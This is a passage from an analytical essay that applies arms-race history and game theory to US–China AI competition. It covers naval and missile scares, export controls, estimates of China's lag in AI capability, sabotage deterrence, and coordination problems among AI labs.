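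One factor is how easily an outsider can distinguish military from civilian use. This depends on whether the two versions look different, are made differently, or are deployed differently, and on how quickly someone could convert one into the other. Another factor is integration, or how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, which is greatest for cheap technologies with many uses.

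An agreement is harder to reach when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike, because inspectors must look more closely to catch cheating. It is also harder when the technology is widespread, because close inspection then exposes secrets that have nothing to do with the agreement.

| | Easy to tell military from civilian use | Hard to tell military from civilian use |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow use** | Best prospects for a deal. Example: mature long-range missiles | Modest prospects, with intrusive inspections. Example: nuclear technology |
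| **Widespread use** | Modest prospects, with observation from outside or restricted inspections. Examples: warships and aircraft | "Dead zone", where most deals fail. Examples: cyber weapons, modern space systems and AI |

Vaynman and Volpe tested these predictions on 24 weapons technologies. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so checking its use requires inspectors on site. States accepted inspectors because nuclear plants are separate from most other military and economic activity. In 1967 West German officials feared that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear industrial secrets, but raised no security worries beyond the civil nuclear programme.

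In orbit, a net for clearing debris closely resembles a weapon for catching satellites, and by the 1970s the superpowers used satellites for many purposes. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it could not verify a comprehensive ban on anti-satellite weapons, and that inspections might reveal too much about other American systems.

The pattern fits most of the cases, but that finding depends on Vaynman and Volpe's own judgements about how to classify each technology and why negotiations failed. They also accept that politics affects the outcome, and in some cases they could not separate its effect from the technology's.

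Some expect efforts to control military AI to fail because the difference between a civilian and a military system may lie deep in its code, and a state that let inspectors read the code would expose much else. This is a strong argument against a treaty that bans military AI and permits civilian AI. It is weaker against a limit on the size of all training runs, because inspectors would not need to know what a run was for, and counting chips would reveal less than reading code.

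Governments might also create a visible difference where none exists. In a chapter of the RAND volume by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would require military AI to carry digital watermarks or run on distinctive hardware. They cite rockets as a precedent. In the early 1960s, American and Soviet missiles and space rockets had similar launch sites. By the 1970s, the missiles were in hardened underground silos, while space rockets still stood above ground.

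The precedent has a weakness. The superpowers buried their missiles to protect them from attack, but a military that hides a project inside a commercial data centre has no similar reason of its own to label it. A watermark can identify a declared military system, but a missing watermark does not prove that a system is civilian.

### Counting battleships

Warships are among the easiest weapons to recognise. They have heavy guns and armour that merchant ships lack, and intelligence services can watch them being built. The great powers limited their navies by treaty in 1922 and 1930 without inspections. The earlier naval race between Britain and Germany should therefore have been easy to interpret.

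Germany published its plans for naval expansion. According to 1914-1918-online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015), navy bills of 1898 and 1900 set out a huge building programme, aimed at two large warships for every three British ones. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who designed the programme, hoped that such a fleet would force Britain to accept Germany as an equal world power. Britain then built HMS *Dreadnought*, a much larger battleship that changed warship design. Germany adopted the new type in a 1906 bill that provided for three large ships a year, and a 1908 bill raised the rate to four a year for four years.

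Until well after 1906, British naval planners worried more about France and Russia than about Germany. They used the two-power standard as their benchmark, which required Britain to have more modern battleships and battle cruisers than the next two navies combined.

In the autumn of 1908, reports reached London that Germany had secretly ordered ships from the 1909 programme ahead of schedule. The published timetable implied that Germany would have 13 dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912, against 18 for Britain. At its building rate of four a year, Germany might instead have 17 if it finished one year's ships early, or 21 if it finished two years' ships early.

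Matthew Seligmann's *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare* shows that the reports were partly right. Germany had promised two contracts, to shipyards in Danzig and Hamburg, months before the official date of April 1, 1909. Tirpitz admitted this to the German parliament at the end of March. He said he had wanted a better price and still expected delivery 36 months after the official date. If the Danzig yard had started early, he said, it was to avoid laying off workers.

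British officials had heard a similar explanation before the scare began. The British naval attaché in Berlin, Philip Dumas, later recalled reporting in August 1908 that the Germans were bringing work forward to keep their shipyards busy during a slump. Ten days after speaking to Dumas, the head of the navy, Admiral John Fisher, wrote much the same to the navy minister, Reginald McKenna. The Admiralty still came to treat the early orders as a threat.

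One reason was that Tirpitz had previously denied ordering ships ahead of schedule. Fisher said that Britain needed "a large margin against lying". Gerald Spicer, a Foreign Office official, argued that Britain should judge the Germans by what they could do when the need arose, whatever they said they intended. A commercial motive cannot reassure someone who reasons this way, because a shipyard has the same capacity whether it works early to keep its staff or to win a war.

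Britain had ordered only two dreadnoughts the year before. A public campaign now demanded eight, under the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait", and the government eventually ordered them all. The Admiralty had overestimated how fast German yards could work. Germany had ten dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912, and neither of the two German ships ordered early entered service early.

### What the arms firms added

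Some of the warnings came from companies that stood to profit from them. H. H. Mulliner, who managed the Coventry Ordnance Works, told the government in 1906 that the German arms maker Krupp was greatly expanding its capacity to make naval guns. According to Arming All Sides' *Mulliner & The Big Navy Scare*, his claims stimulated a huge increase in naval spending, and Winston Churchill later admitted they were entirely false.

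Seligmann attributes less influence to Mulliner. The Admiralty already knew that Krupp was expanding, and an official asked for confirmation from "an unprejudiced source". The two accounts are partly compatible, since the early orders were real but the faster completion was not. Seligmann is more persuasive on Mulliner's influence because he traces what the Admiralty knew and when.

The suspicion of commercial interest remains, however. One of the Admiralty's most trusted sources was Trevor Dawson, a former naval officer who had become a senior executive at Vickers, another arms manufacturer. Dawson reported that Krupp was buying 1,020 tons of nickel for the second half of 1909, about as much as the main British arms firms used in a year. Because nickel went into armour and heavy guns, the Admiralty saw the purchase as a sign of large-scale armament, a conclusion from which Vickers, like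 Coventry, stood to gain.

Industry and domestic politics also made the naval race harder to slow. According to 1914-1918-online, naval cuts would have hurt particular firms and the wider economy in both countries, and political parties and the press treated a strong navy as a test of national strength.

### Why the talks failed and the race slackened

In February 1912 the British war minister, Richard Haldane, went to Berlin to seek a settlement. Germany wanted Britain to promise neutrality in a future European war. Britain wanted a substantial cut in German shipbuilding, and neither gave way. Tirpitz could block any deal he disliked, and Britain mainly wanted to keep its superiority at a lower cost. Counting ships would have made an agreement easier to check, but the two governments did not agree on how many ships to allow or what Britain should offer in return.

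Churchill, who had become navy minister, then proposed a "naval holiday", a pause in building battleships. 1914-1918-online dismisses this later talk of arms limits as propaganda. Maurer (2014) calls it a remarkable and persistent effort to halt the competition, and thinks Germany would have done better to work with Churchill. Both can be partly right. Churchill may have been sincere, but a pause would have preserved Britain's lead, so Berlin had reason to refuse it.

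The naval race slowed without an agreement. Britain raised taxes to pay for its ships, while Germany struggled to find the money and many Germans wanted to put the army first. After 1911, Germany began two or three large ships a year under its navy laws, down from four. Britain entered the war with 45 dreadnoughts and battle cruisers built or under construction, and Germany with 26. The race did not cause the decision for war in July 1914, though the distrust it had created made diplomacy harder.

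Being able to count the ships limited how long the scare of 1909 could last. By 1912 Britain could see that the extra German ships had not appeared, and perceptive observers in Germany could see that their country was not going to catch up. Counting did not prevent the scare, though, and it may have helped the public campaign, since a demand for eight battleships made a good slogan.

### Data centres, chips and models

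AI has no equivalent of the German navy laws, which set a shipbuilding schedule years ahead. Companies announce investment plans and change them when customers, money or electricity fall short. Data centres are also harder to interpret than dreadnoughts, because a government may be able to count a rival's data centres and still not know whether they are mainly used to answer customers' questions or to train a more powerful model.

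Data centres, like the railway in the 1903 memo, earn money in peacetime and could be valuable in a conflict. Jervis's test of commercial value helps only with extreme cases, such as a huge computing cluster on a closed military site, because an ordinary frontier lab may also spend months training a model on a cluster that serves no outside customers.

Large chip purchases are just as ambiguous. A Chinese company that expects tighter American export controls has a good business reason to buy chips before it needs them. To outsiders, its stockpile could look like preparation for a sudden push, much as Krupp's nickel did. The buyer might not know yet what it will use the chips for.

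A model release gives better evidence of what a company can do than of what its government intends. Companies release models to win customers, and competitors can then test the models. A state hoping to surprise its rivals would prefer secrecy. But a company may also hold back a model because it is unfinished, unsafe or too expensive to run, so withholding one is not clear evidence of hostility.

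In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe expect major advances to remain fairly visible because companies benefit from publicity, but they warn that commercial activity could also hide military work. A rival would then know a lot about AI development but little about the military work that worried it most.

For now, neither government seems to treat the other's investment as an emergency. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* reports that American officials believe they are ahead and can stay there. Most accounts of Chinese thinking describe a gradual competition in which spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model. This evidence is indirect, based on what officials and experts let others see, but it is consistent with both governments having tolerated years of enormous investment.

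That calm could end without any change in the pace of investment. The early German contracts alarmed London partly because they contradicted what Tirpitz had said. If Washington discovered a secret military project in a supposedly commercial Chinese data centre, or Beijing discovered one in an American data centre, hundreds of other data centres would look more suspicious. In the earlier calculation, such a discovery could raise a government's starting figure from 10% to 20%.

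### Export controls as moves in the race

Some moves in the AI race are much easier to interpret. An export control has a date, a published text and an obvious target. It also costs the country's own companies sales, so a rival has little reason to mistake it for ordinary business.

On October 7, 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, saying it wanted to keep the technology from helping China's military. But three weeks earlier, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. Beijing concluded that the restrictions served this broader goal. In March 2023, China's president, Xi Jinping, accused Western countries, led by the United States, of trying to contain and suppress China.

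China's first formal answer was a legal complaint, but later ones were faster and did more damage.

| American move | Chinese answer | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| October 7, 2022: controls on advanced chips and chip-making equipment | December 12, 2022: complaint to the World Trade Organization | About two months |
| December 2, 2024: tighter controls on chip-making equipment and memory chips | December 3, 2024: ban on exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which have uses in electronics and weapons | One day |
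| September 29, 2025: controls extended to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms | October 9, 2025: broad licensing rules for rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics | Ten days |

The last pair came during a wider trade dispute, so China was probably responding to more than the ownership rule. President Trump then threatened an additional 100% tariff from November 1. He and Xi met on October 30, and both governments agreed to suspend their new controls for a year. For a few weeks the rivals had a clear dispute, a deadline and two leaders able to make a deal, much as in an acute crisis, but without a threat of fighting.

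Both governments clearly treated some of these controls as escalation, but they responded only with trade measures. They could also bargain over the controls, because a government can suspend a rule at once and its rival can easily check that it has. A government cannot undo the research that a new data centre has already made possible, so the moves that cause the most open anger may be easier to reverse than the investment that attracts less attention.

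It is less clear how much the chip controls have slowed China. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe argue that the controls have not stopped the United States and China from moving towards rough parity, and point to DeepSeek's competitive models. But DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. The controls may have hindered Chinese companies even if they did not prevent China from catching up. They also gave China a stronger reason to develop its own chips.

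China's latest proposal is harder to interpret. On October 16, 2026, it published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not using them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft also exempts technology that is already public. China's commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, 2026) reports that exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until a final list takes effect.

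These exemptions make the draft look more like an attempt to keep valuable know-how at home than to cut foreigners off from Chinese AI. It could also be a response to the American chip controls, something to trade away in later talks, or both. Since the list is still a proposal, Washington does not yet have a final measure to respond to. How China grants licences will be better evidence of its purpose than the length of the list. If China routinely approved most buyers but repeatedly refused American ones, that would be hard to explain as a precaution against misuse.

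## Progress that rivals cannot see

A government can misread the purpose of a rival's data centre, but it knows the data centre exists. Other kinds of progress leave nothing to photograph. This causes trouble even when nobody has a secret project, because a government that could miss one has to decide how far to trust a rival that appears to be doing nothing.

### Why hidden investment can lead to war

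Powell's condition for war takes the shift in power as given. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) points out that most large and rapid shifts result from a state's decision to invest in its armed forces. A rival can try to deter that investment, but whether it succeeds depends on what it can see.

Their basic model has two states and two periods. In the first period, the weaker state, the target, privately decides whether to invest in new weapons, which cost it *k* and arrive only in the second period. If it invests, the stronger state, the deterrer, finds out with probability *s*. The deterrer never gets a false alarm. It then either attacks, which stops the weapons from arriving, or offers the target a share of whatever they are dividing. In the second period, a target with new weapons can demand a larger share.

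Let *G* be the value of that larger share and *C* the value that a war would destroy. Peace holds if *G* is less than *k*, because the weapons aren't worth buying. It also holds if *G* is less than *C*, because the deterrer would rather live with the weapons than fight.

The danger comes when *G* is larger than both. If the deterrer sees everything, the target knows that investing would bring an attack and no weapons. It therefore doesn't invest, and the deterrer has no reason to attack. Peace also holds if the deterrer sees enough. A target that invests escapes notice with probability 1 − *s*, so it holds back as long as

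(1 − *s*)*G* ≤ *k*.

When detection is worse than that, both states choose at random in equilibrium. If the target never invested, the deterrer would never attack, and the target could gain by investing in secret. If the target always invested, the deterrer would always attack, and the target would have wasted its money. Debs and Monteiro show that the target invests with probability *C*/(*sC* + (1 − *s*)*G*). A deterrer that has seen no sign of investment holds back with probability *k*/((1 − *s*)*G*) and otherwise attacks without evidence, sometimes hitting a target that never invested.

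The table shows this calculation for *G* = 0.4, *C* = 0.2 and *k* = 0.1, where the states divide a prize of 1 in each period.

| Chance of detecting an investment | Chance that the target invests | Chance of an attack | Share of attacks on a target that did not invest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 57% | 71% | 40% |
| 50% | 67% | 67% | 25% |
| 70% | 77% | 62% | 6% |
| 75% or more | 0% | 0% | None |

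Better detection makes mistaken attacks rarer, but it hardly reduces the total number of attacks until detection reaches 75%, when investment and war both stop. Below that level, the target invests more often as detection improves, because the deterrer trusts a clean report more, which gives the target more room to cheat. Real governments don't randomise as neatly as the players in this game, and the sudden drop to zero is partly due to the game's simplicity. Still, a modest improvement in surveillance may prevent fewer attacks than hoped.

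The deterrer could instead offer the target better terms for staying unarmed. In a longer version of the game, this can fail even when both states are very patient, because the more the deterrer concedes, the more tempting it is to attack and disarm the target without making concessions.

### Iraq, and officials who were already sure

Debs and Monteiro illustrate the model with the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003, which was meant to stop weapons programmes that turned out not to be active. In their account, Washington could not be sure what Iraq was doing and feared that it might acquire new weapons before anyone could stop it. Washington also expected a war to be easy and effective enough to justify launching one on ambiguous evidence.

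The political scientist David Lake, whose own explanation of the war they had challenged, replied on the blog Duck of Minerva. He agreed with much of their account but asked where the uncertainty had been. By his reading, everyone in the Bush administration was wrongly convinced that Iraq was developing weapons of mass destruction.

Debs and Monteiro say that Saddam Hussein could not prove that he had no weapons of mass destruction, but Lake thinks their model overlooks how little he tried. Lake says Saddam spent years deliberately obscuring what he had, because he also wanted to deter Iran and his own potentially rebellious Shia majority. Lake also argues that the administration counted the cost of removing Saddam but ignored the cost of governing Iraq afterwards, so its judgement that war would be cheap was unreasonable as well as wrong.

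Lake's account of how the decision was made is persuasive, but secrecy also helps explain it. Officials could hold a false belief so firmly partly because nobody could check it. Still, his objection implies that better intelligence can achieve less than the model suggests, because the deterrer in the model revises its beliefs correctly whenever evidence arrives, and the officials Lake describes had stopped doing so.

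### What one warning sign is worth

Real intelligence also produces false alarms, which the model leaves out. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival is sprinting, or making an all-out secret push for superintelligence. It then learns that several leading researchers have dropped out of public view. Suppose this happens in 80% of real sprints, but also 30% of the time when there is no sprint.

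In 100 such situations, the rival would be sprinting in 20 and would show the sign in 16 of those. It would also show the sign in 24 of the 80 situations where it was not sprinting. The rival would therefore be sprinting in 16 of the 40 situations where the sign appears, or 40%. Seeing the sign doubles the government's estimate from 20%, but the rival is still more likely not to be sprinting.

Whether a 40% chance of a real sprint justifies an attack depends on the stakes. Suppose a successful sprint would cause a loss of 100, while an attack would cause a loss of 30 and always work. The expected loss from doing nothing is 20 before the sign and 40 after it, so the sign makes attacking the better choice. Doing nothing would still be better if an attack caused a loss of 50. It would also be better if an attack causing a loss of 30 had only an even chance of stopping a real sprint, because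 the total expected loss from attacking would then be 50.

Waiting can be better than either attacking at once or doing nothing. Suppose a second, independent and equally reliable sign may appear within a few months. If it appears, the estimate rises to 64% and the government attacks. If it doesn't, the estimate falls to 16% and the government does nothing. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the expected loss from waiting is 23, compared with 30 from attacking at once.

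That assumes the rival can't finish before the second report. If a real sprint has a 10% chance of doing so, the average loss from waiting rises to about 25. Waiting remains the better choice until that chance reaches about 31%. In a slow race, a government nearly always has time to wait for another report, but it loses that option if it comes to believe the race is almost over.

None of this helps a government that is already convinced its rival is sprinting. Officials who began 99% sure would still be 97% sure after looking for the sign and not finding it.

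A government can also take smaller measures that make its rival's behaviour easier to interpret. *Hedging for Better Bets* models a declining state that uses limited containment short of war. Containment reduces what a hostile rising state can gain by pretending to cooperate, so cooperation becomes better evidence of good intentions. In the model, this evidence is enough to prevent war even when the shift in power is large. Chip controls might work this way if Washington eased them in return for openness, though Beijing has so far seen them as an attempt to hold China back.

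### The missile gap

Between 1957 and 1961, many American officials believed that the Soviet Union was, or soon would be, far ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). The Soviets had tested one in August 1957 and launched the first satellite, Sputnik, that October. In November, a panel of advisers warned the president of a "missile gap". By the summer of 1958, the Air Force and the CIA thought the Soviets would almost certainly have several hundred ICBMs by 1960 or 1961. *Are you really in a race?* takes this account from the memoir of Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear strategy at RAND at the time.

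In August 1960 the intelligence agencies admitted in their joint estimate, printed in the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, that they had no direct evidence of how many ICBMs the Soviets were making and had not positively identified a single operational launch site. They based their forecasts instead on Soviet strategic ideas and production habits, and on the "strong incentives" Moscow had to build a large force. A CIA memo, *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), lists what each service had predicted.

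| | Soviet ICBMs on launchers, mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force | 200 | 700 |
| CIA | 150 | 400 |
| Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |

The Air Force, which expected the Soviets to seek outright superiority, gave the highest figures. The Army's head of intelligence dissented in a footnote, writing that much of the direct evidence was negative and that dismissing it as insufficient led to "unrealistic over-estimation".

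An incomplete search that finds nothing can rule out a large force fairly well, even though it can't rule out a small one. If a government has searched half the places where a launch site could be, it has an even chance of missing a single site but only a 1 in 32 chance of missing all of five scattered sites.

Satellite pictures corrected the belief in a missile gap. Military Wiki recounts that in January 1961 the new defence secretary, Robert McNamara, and his deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, who had firmly believed in the gap, personally examined pictures from the Corona satellites. The launchers for the first Soviet ICBM were large and easy to spot, but the two men found none.

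The official figures took longer to change. More pictures arrived that summer, along with reports on the troubled Soviet programme from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer spying for the West. According to Weapons and Warfare, this material had no immediate effect because it clashed so sharply with what analysts expected and they were not yet sure of Penkovsky. The figures changed in September, when the estimate in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers. Analysts had by then identified missile bases in the field that closely resembled the installations at the test range, so they knew what to look for. They believed they had good coverage of more than half the likely areas. The Air Force's intelligence chief still estimated about 50 launchers.

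Even the new estimate may have been too high. Ellsberg put the true count at four missiles, all at one site, against about forty American ICBMs. Nobody could have inferred so low a count from the agencies' earlier disagreement, because the whole range of their estimates, from 50 to 200, was wrong.

They wrongly assumed that the Soviets would build whatever they had the means and motive to build. Moscow had apparently decided to deploy only a few of its cumbersome first missiles and wait for a better design. Khrushchev encouraged the error by boasting that his factories turned out missiles "like sausages". He and Saddam both had reasons to look more dangerous than they were, so a state that isn't racing can't be relied on to say so.

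The United States meanwhile rushed to build missiles. *Are you really in a race?* suggests that the scare brought the build-up of ICBMs forward by around five years. That figure is a guess about what would have happened without the scare, but the direction is probably right. The essay adds that correcting the record may have helped to bring on the Cuban crisis a year later. In October 1961 Gilpatric announced in a speech that the United States knew it was ahead. Khrushchev had just withdrawn an ultimatum over Berlin, and the speech looked like a deliberate humiliation.

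Other races began in the same way. In the mid-1950s the Americans estimated that the Soviets had hundreds of long-range bombers. In 1956 the Soviets had 30 of the new type that the Americans feared, and they built only 93 in all, while the United States built a fleet of more than 2,500. In the 1970s the Soviet Union ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, partly because it assumed that the Americans, who had already closed their own programme, were cheating on the treaty banning such weapons.

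### What an outsider can see of an AI project

Corona settled the question because a large missile force needs many large launch sites. Parts of AI development are as easy to see as those sites, but others are almost invisible.

| Part of an AI project | What a foreign government can see |
|---|---|
| Buildings and power | A great deal, since the largest data centres use vast amounts of electricity and give off heat |
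| Chips | Legal sales and shipments, but not everything that smugglers bring in |
| Released models | What they can do in tests, and for open-weight models, which anyone can download, the finished model itself |
| Algorithms and training methods | Only what the developers publish or spies obtain |
| Unreleased models | Very little without spies inside the company |

As Hendrycks and Khoja note, companies can't easily put data centres of this size underground. A rival can therefore roughly estimate a country's computing power, but it can't see how well the country's researchers use that power. A good new algorithm may fit in a few pages of code. A rival that searched half the likely places would probably find many of dozens of launch sites, but it could easily miss one idea in one laboratory.

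Chinese progress has surprised Americans in this way at least twice. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built with much less money and infrastructure than comparable American models required. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, recalls that hardly anyone had heard of the company before it wiped $1 trillion off American technology stocks. Senior policymakers from the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised, as did many leading developers. DeepSeek credited advances in algorithms, among other things, so counting its chips would have been a poor way to forecast its progress.

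The surprise was short-lived because DeepSeek published the model. If a state made a breakthrough in a secret sprint, rivals might learn of it only from what the state did with it.

On July 16, 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. It beat two of the best American models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in tests of building websites and other parts of software that users see. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) declared that America's commanding lead was gone. American officials had been relying on estimates that China was six to twelve months behind.

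A week later, the British and American governments' testing bodies gave a different picture in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In each of 41 tasks, models had to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The strongest American models gained full control of the program in 20 tasks on average, and Kimi K3 in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models. Kimi K3 was close to the leading models in one skill but well behind in another that matters more to a military planner.

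### How far behind is China?

Estimates of China's lag differ even for a single model. In May 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, V4 matched American models about two months old.

CAISI assumes that a model's chance of success at a task depends on the difference between the model's ability and the task's difficulty. It estimates both from the results of 35 models on 16 sets of tests, which places every model on one scale, and then compares the American and Chinese trend lines. It also uses private tests that developers can't have prepared for. On one of these, which involves rewriting programs in another language, DeepSeek's V4 scored 44% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI fixed its set of tests in advance, so its longer estimate of the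 lag deserves more weight than DeepSeek's, although CAISI is an American government body judging a rival's product.

Other estimates in months are broadly similar. On an index that Epoch AI, a research group, builds from many tests, Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. The Decoder reports that Britain's AI Security Institute put open models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months for open-weight models in the first part of 2026. These last two estimates cover open models from any country, so they are only a rough guide to how far China trails.

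Percentage estimates make the gap sound much smaller. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford University's AI Index put the best Chinese model 2.7% behind the best American one. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated the gap at 6% in June, down from 9% in May, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%.

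A gap of a few percentage points can hide a large difference when both models score close to 100%. On one mathematics test in CAISI's set, GPT-5.5 scored 99% and V4 scored 96%, so V4 got four times as many questions wrong. The same three-point gap in the middle of the scale, such as 53% against 50%, would mean almost nothing.

A lag in months is easier to interpret, but it depends on the method of measurement. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains that companies release models at intervals, so a Chinese model rarely matches an American one exactly. Suppose American models score 100 in January and 120 in July, and a Chinese model scores 110 in August. The lag is seven months if measured from the January model, which the Chinese model beats, or one month if measured from the July model, which it doesn't match. A smooth line through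 the American scores would reach 110 in April, making the lag four months. scaling01 prefers the smooth line, as CAISI does.

All these figures compare models that outsiders can test. When Kimi K3 appeared, OpenAI and Anthropic were already building GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. Chinese companies may also have stronger models they haven't released. If unreleased models are counted, the lag between the two countries' best models could be longer or shorter than any published estimate.

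In the latest forecast, published in late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could widen to nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation. Distillation means training one model on another's answers, and Anthropic has accused Moonshot and other Chinese companies of doing it on an industrial scale.

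Distillation also affects what the lag would mean if one side slowed down. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate the capability that China produces with its own chips, talent and data from the capability it gets from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. If much of it comes from the United States, an American pause would slow China as well, and a short lag would be less reason to fear pausing. If China produces most of it independently, it could use the pause to pull ahead. Washington therefore needs to know where Chinese capability comes from, which test scores don't show.

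### Can sabotage deter what nobody can see?

MAIM's threat of sabotage works only if each side can tell how far the other has progressed. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold gives four reasons to doubt that they can.

The easiest things to watch, such as chips, computing power and data centres, may be poor guides to progress, as R1 suggested. Arnold wants governments to track algorithms, model designs, more efficient use of data, talent and energy as well. He also expects progress to come in bursts that could be over before spies understand them. The work is spread across at least a dozen American laboratories building frontier models, some of them at several sites. Spying may itself cause trouble, because an agent who can see how close a rival is to superintelligence can probably steal what is needed to catch up.

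Because of these problems, Washington might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and sabotage a project that didn't exist, or it might miss a new model design and do nothing. Arnold thinks the fear of missing something could lead each side to strike first, because each would expect a rival who suspects a breakthrough to attack anyway. A state that was ahead would also have good reason to plant evidence that it was behind, the opposite of Khrushchev's bluff.

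Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but they argue that any race to superintelligence carries these dangers, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. David Abecassis argued that fully automated research could reach superintelligence within days or weeks. They reply that most projections range from months to years.

They are right that MAIM didn't make rivals' progress hard to see. But the proposal would also have states prepare better means of sabotage, and Debs and Monteiro's model shows the effect of doing so when visibility stays poor. In the earlier example with a 50% chance of detection, we can lower the cost of an attack from 0.2 to 0.05, since corrupting a training run costs less than a war.

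| | Attack costs 0.2 | Attack costs 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the target invests | 67% | 22% |
| Chance of an attack | 67% | 56% |
| Share of attacks on a target that did not invest | 25% | 70% |

When sabotage takes few resources, it deters the target, as Hendrycks and Khoja say it would, and the target invests a third as often. But most of the remaining attacks hit an innocent target, as Arnold fears. How bad that is depends on whether the victim treats sabotage as a nuisance or as the start of a war.

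The length of the delay also matters. In the longer version of the game, suppose an attack lowers the deterrer's payoff by 0.2, and a payoff in the next round is worth 0.9 times as much as the same payoff now. If the deterrer expects the target to keep trying, an attack that delays the target by one round makes sense only against a gain of more than about 0.12 a round. An attack that delays it by twenty rounds makes sense against a gain of 0.025. If sabotage only sends developers back to a saved copy of their model, as MIRI expects, states have less reason to use it on weak evidence, but it would also deter less.

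In this example, both the sprinting and the attacks disappear once the chance of detection reaches 75%, however cheap sabotage is. That makes verification the most valuable part of MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest checking where chips are and using AI to help inspect data centres. Arnold objects that some of the tools don't exist yet and may arrive too late. Such checks would also work best on chips and buildings, which rivals can already see fairly well. They would do less to reveal a better algorithm unless inspectors could see what the chips were running, which companies would be very reluctant to allow.

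## Companies, not governments, make the moves

A handful of companies decide when to train and release the next AI system, although most of the models so far have two governments as players. Kennedy and Khrushchev could each commit a state to a bargain, whereas the head of a frontier lab can commit only one company, and only while its board and investors agree. Companies cannot sign treaties, and a lab that promises restraint today may have a different chief executive next year.

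Companies can back out of even their written safety promises. Under OpenAI's safety rules, the *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards and OpenAI's leaders can reject its advice. In April 2025 OpenAI added that it might adjust its requirements if another company released a high-risk system without similar protections. By August 2026 it was rewriting the rules. Each change may have been sensible, but competitors can't rely on a promise that OpenAI can revise on its own.

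### When one volunteer is enough

Adding players can make it less likely that anyone acts, even when any one of them could protect everyone. Suppose several labs notice the same warning sign, and a single public warning would lead all of them to fix the problem. The lab that speaks up loses some sales, so each would rather another lab did it. This is called the volunteer's dilemma, and with two players it closely resembles Chicken, with volunteering in place of swerving.

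Let *n* be the number of players, *c* the cost of volunteering and *b* the larger benefit that everyone receives if at least one player volunteers. Suppose each player stays out with probability *q*. A volunteer is sure of *b* − *c*. A player who stays out gets *b* unless all the others stay out too, which is worth *b*(1 − *q*^(*n*−1)) on average. In equilibrium the two are equal, so *q*^(*n*−1) = *c*/*b*, and the chance that nobody volunteers is

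*q*^*n* = (*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n*−1)).

The table shows the result when volunteering costs half of what it brings each player.

| Players | Chance that a given player volunteers | Chance that nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 29% | 35% |
| 5 | 16% | 42% |
| 10 | 7% | 46% |

Each extra player gives the others more reason to hope that someone else will volunteer. Reducing what a volunteer loses helps a great deal, though. If volunteering meant losing a tenth of the benefit, five players would all stay out only 6% of the time. A government could reduce that loss by protecting companies from penalties for reporting dangers.

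The formula assumes identical players who cannot talk to each other. Real labs can talk, and one of them may be the obvious volunteer because it has the best evidence or the least to lose.

### When one lab stopping is not enough

Halting development differs from sounding an alarm because when one lab halts, the others can carry on and may take its customers. Suppose each of five labs has an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster in which every lab would lose 100, and a lab that stops loses 10. If all five continue, the chance of a disaster is 22.6%. A lab that stops alone lowers it to 18.5%, so it gives up 10 to avoid an expected loss of about 4. If all five stopped, each would give up 10 to avoid an expected loss of 22.6.

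This is a Prisoner's Dilemma with five players, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) used the same label for the labs' position in July. The example probably overstates how much the labs would lose by stopping together, because much of a lab's loss from pausing comes from falling behind its rivals, and no lab falls behind if they all pause.

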